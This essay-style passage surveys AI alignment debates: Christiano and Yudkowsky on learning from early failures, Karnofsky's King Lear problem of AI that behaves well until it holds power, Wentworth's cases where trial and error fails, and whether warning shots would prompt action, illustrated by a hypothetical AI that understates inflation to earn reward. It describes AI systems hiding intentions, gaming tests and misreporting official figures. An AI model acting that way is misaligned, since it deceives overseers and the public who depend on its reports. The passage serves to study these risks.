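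Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that there may be no clear alarm beforehand. He also agrees that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. But he says Yudkowsky often confuses the need to succeed on the first critical try with the claim that people can't learn anything useful from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can study small-scale versions of the problem, including AI systems that behave well only to deceive their developers. In his view, the lack of an event that forces people to solve alignment makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not nearly as much harder for science.

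Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether AI systems would hide their abilities. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky often imagines systems that wait quietly until they can win. Christiano replies that training selects against this because it rewards impressive results, so people should see somewhat weaker versions of a dangerous ability first. This is a good argument that abilities will be visible, but a weaker one that intentions will be, since a system can do impressive work and still wait until it can win.

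Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, calls this the King Lear problem. Two of Lear's daughters flattered him while he was deciding how to divide his kingdom, then showed their contempt once they had power. AI systems might likewise behave well as long as people can modify them or shut them down. Behaviour in tests is then a proxy for behaviour in power, and developers can't safely give a system power to see whether the two match. Volkswagen's cars presented a simpler version of this problem. They limited their emissions on the dynamometer, but regulators could also test them on the road.

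Karnofsky also described a "lab mice" problem: AI systems were then too weak to show the deception that researchers most wanted to study. That problem has eased, because researchers now have many examples of models that game tests or conceal what they have done. This supports Christiano's view that people can learn a lot before the critical try, but those lessons may not hold for much stronger systems.

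Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that developers understand their systems well enough to learn such lessons. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Engineers understood every component of the spacecraft and traced the fire's probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe. Six of the seven later moon-landing missions succeeded. By contrast, when an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

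The comparison makes engineering look a little better than it is, because NASA's investigators needed years to explain the Taurus XL failures. But they knew what a sound joint should look like, and developers have no equally precise standard for a trustworthy AI model.

### When trial and error fails

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asks the same question more generally in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He argues that people probably survive if trial and error works for AI, so research should focus on the cases where it doesn't.

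In the simplest case, no collapse is visible because people hide the problems. For example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and they make the program fail silently. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer sees it. Wentworth thinks that training AI on human ratings has the same effect, because it fixes some faults and makes the remaining ones harder for the raters to notice.

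People may also not know what to ask. Someone might use an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, then publish the plans without asking whether the generator could be turned into a bomb. Testing whether it produces electricity would not reveal the danger.

Sometimes the results come too slowly to look like a collapse. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but the damage it did to people's brains took decades to show, and a laboratory test of an engine could not have revealed it. Wentworth suggests that something similar could make people less intelligent or more aggressive over many years, leaving them less able to deal with a later disaster.

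Leaded petrol also shows that people can discover a harm without a collapse. Researchers measured lead in people's blood, and governments eventually banned the fuel for cars. The discovery came late, but it was possible because the harm left something to measure and some of the researchers did not work for the industry. An AI system that controlled the measurements could make both conditions less likely.

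A reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), considers whether developers could start with a reasonably well-controlled AI and carefully improve it until it was fully "corrigible", meaning it reliably accepts correction. Its author still thinks trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

### Whether a warning would bring a response

Even a visible failure helps only if people respond to it. In 2026, advocates of an immediate halt to the development of more general AI proposed conditions that a useful warning must meet. They concluded that there might well be no warning that leads to an adequate response. A pandemic would not meet their conditions, partly because it would be hard to prove that AI had helped create the pathogen. Cyberattacks on power or water supplies would get people's attention, but might mainly increase demand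 for AI defences.

We can also apply the conditions to a gamed economic indicator. Imagine that an AI system produces a country's official price index, and that the government rewards it for good news about living standards. Wages rise by 3% a year and prices by 4%, but the system reports inflation of 2% by giving too much credit for improvements in the quality of goods. After ten years, real wages have officially grown by 10% but actually fallen by 9%. An independent economist then recalculates the index and publishes the result.

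| Condition | Would the economist's discovery meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| It is likely to happen | Uncertain; it depends on access to independent price data |
| It comes in time | Probably; the government can still correct the index |
| People feel it strongly | Partly; they notice their rent, but not the error in the index |
| It is sudden | The publication is, but the loss was about 1% a year |
| It surprises people | Partly; many already distrust official figures |
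| People attribute it to AI | Uncertain; human officials approved the method |
| It makes people want to restrain AI | Unlikely; a better index looks like the obvious answer |
| A suitable policy is ready | Yes for the index, but not for AI in general |

The discovery would probably lead to a corrected index and perhaps the dismissal of a few officials. It would do much less to make people question other AI systems that optimise official figures.

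For people who rely on the index, a correct one solves much of the problem. Under the framework, however, a warning succeeds only if it leads to restraints on AI development that reduce the risk of extinction. This standard fits its authors' commitment to a halt, but many useful corrections count as failures under it.

A long list of conditions can also make success look less likely than it is. If a warning had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it would meet all of them 17% of the time. But the conditions are not independent, since a sudden disaster is more likely to surprise people and make a strong impression. A warning might also lead to action without meeting every condition.

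Yudkowsky and Soares, who also want a halt, add that a clear warning would almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI system, because a superintelligent one would not leave people time to react. Companies could then blame the system's weakness and propose a smarter one as the solution. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the COVID pandemic as a wasted warning. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory leak caused it, but even the possibility did not lead governments to end the riskiest virus research.

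An August 2025 account described the world's response to AI misbehaviour until then as a collective shrug. Many of those early cases came from artificial laboratory tests, whereas the incidents of 2026 reached real websites and a police department. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that the old assumption that there would be no meaningful warnings now looks weaker, partly because AI systems' abilities are so uneven. It recommends preparing in particular for ambiguous warnings, which almost nobody is working on.

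Preparation could be fairly simple for the price index. The statistics office could publish the raw prices, keep a second index that the AI system doesn't produce, and decide in advance how large a gap between the two would trigger an investigation. If prices rose by 4% a year and the official index by 2%, the gap would reach about 4% after two years.
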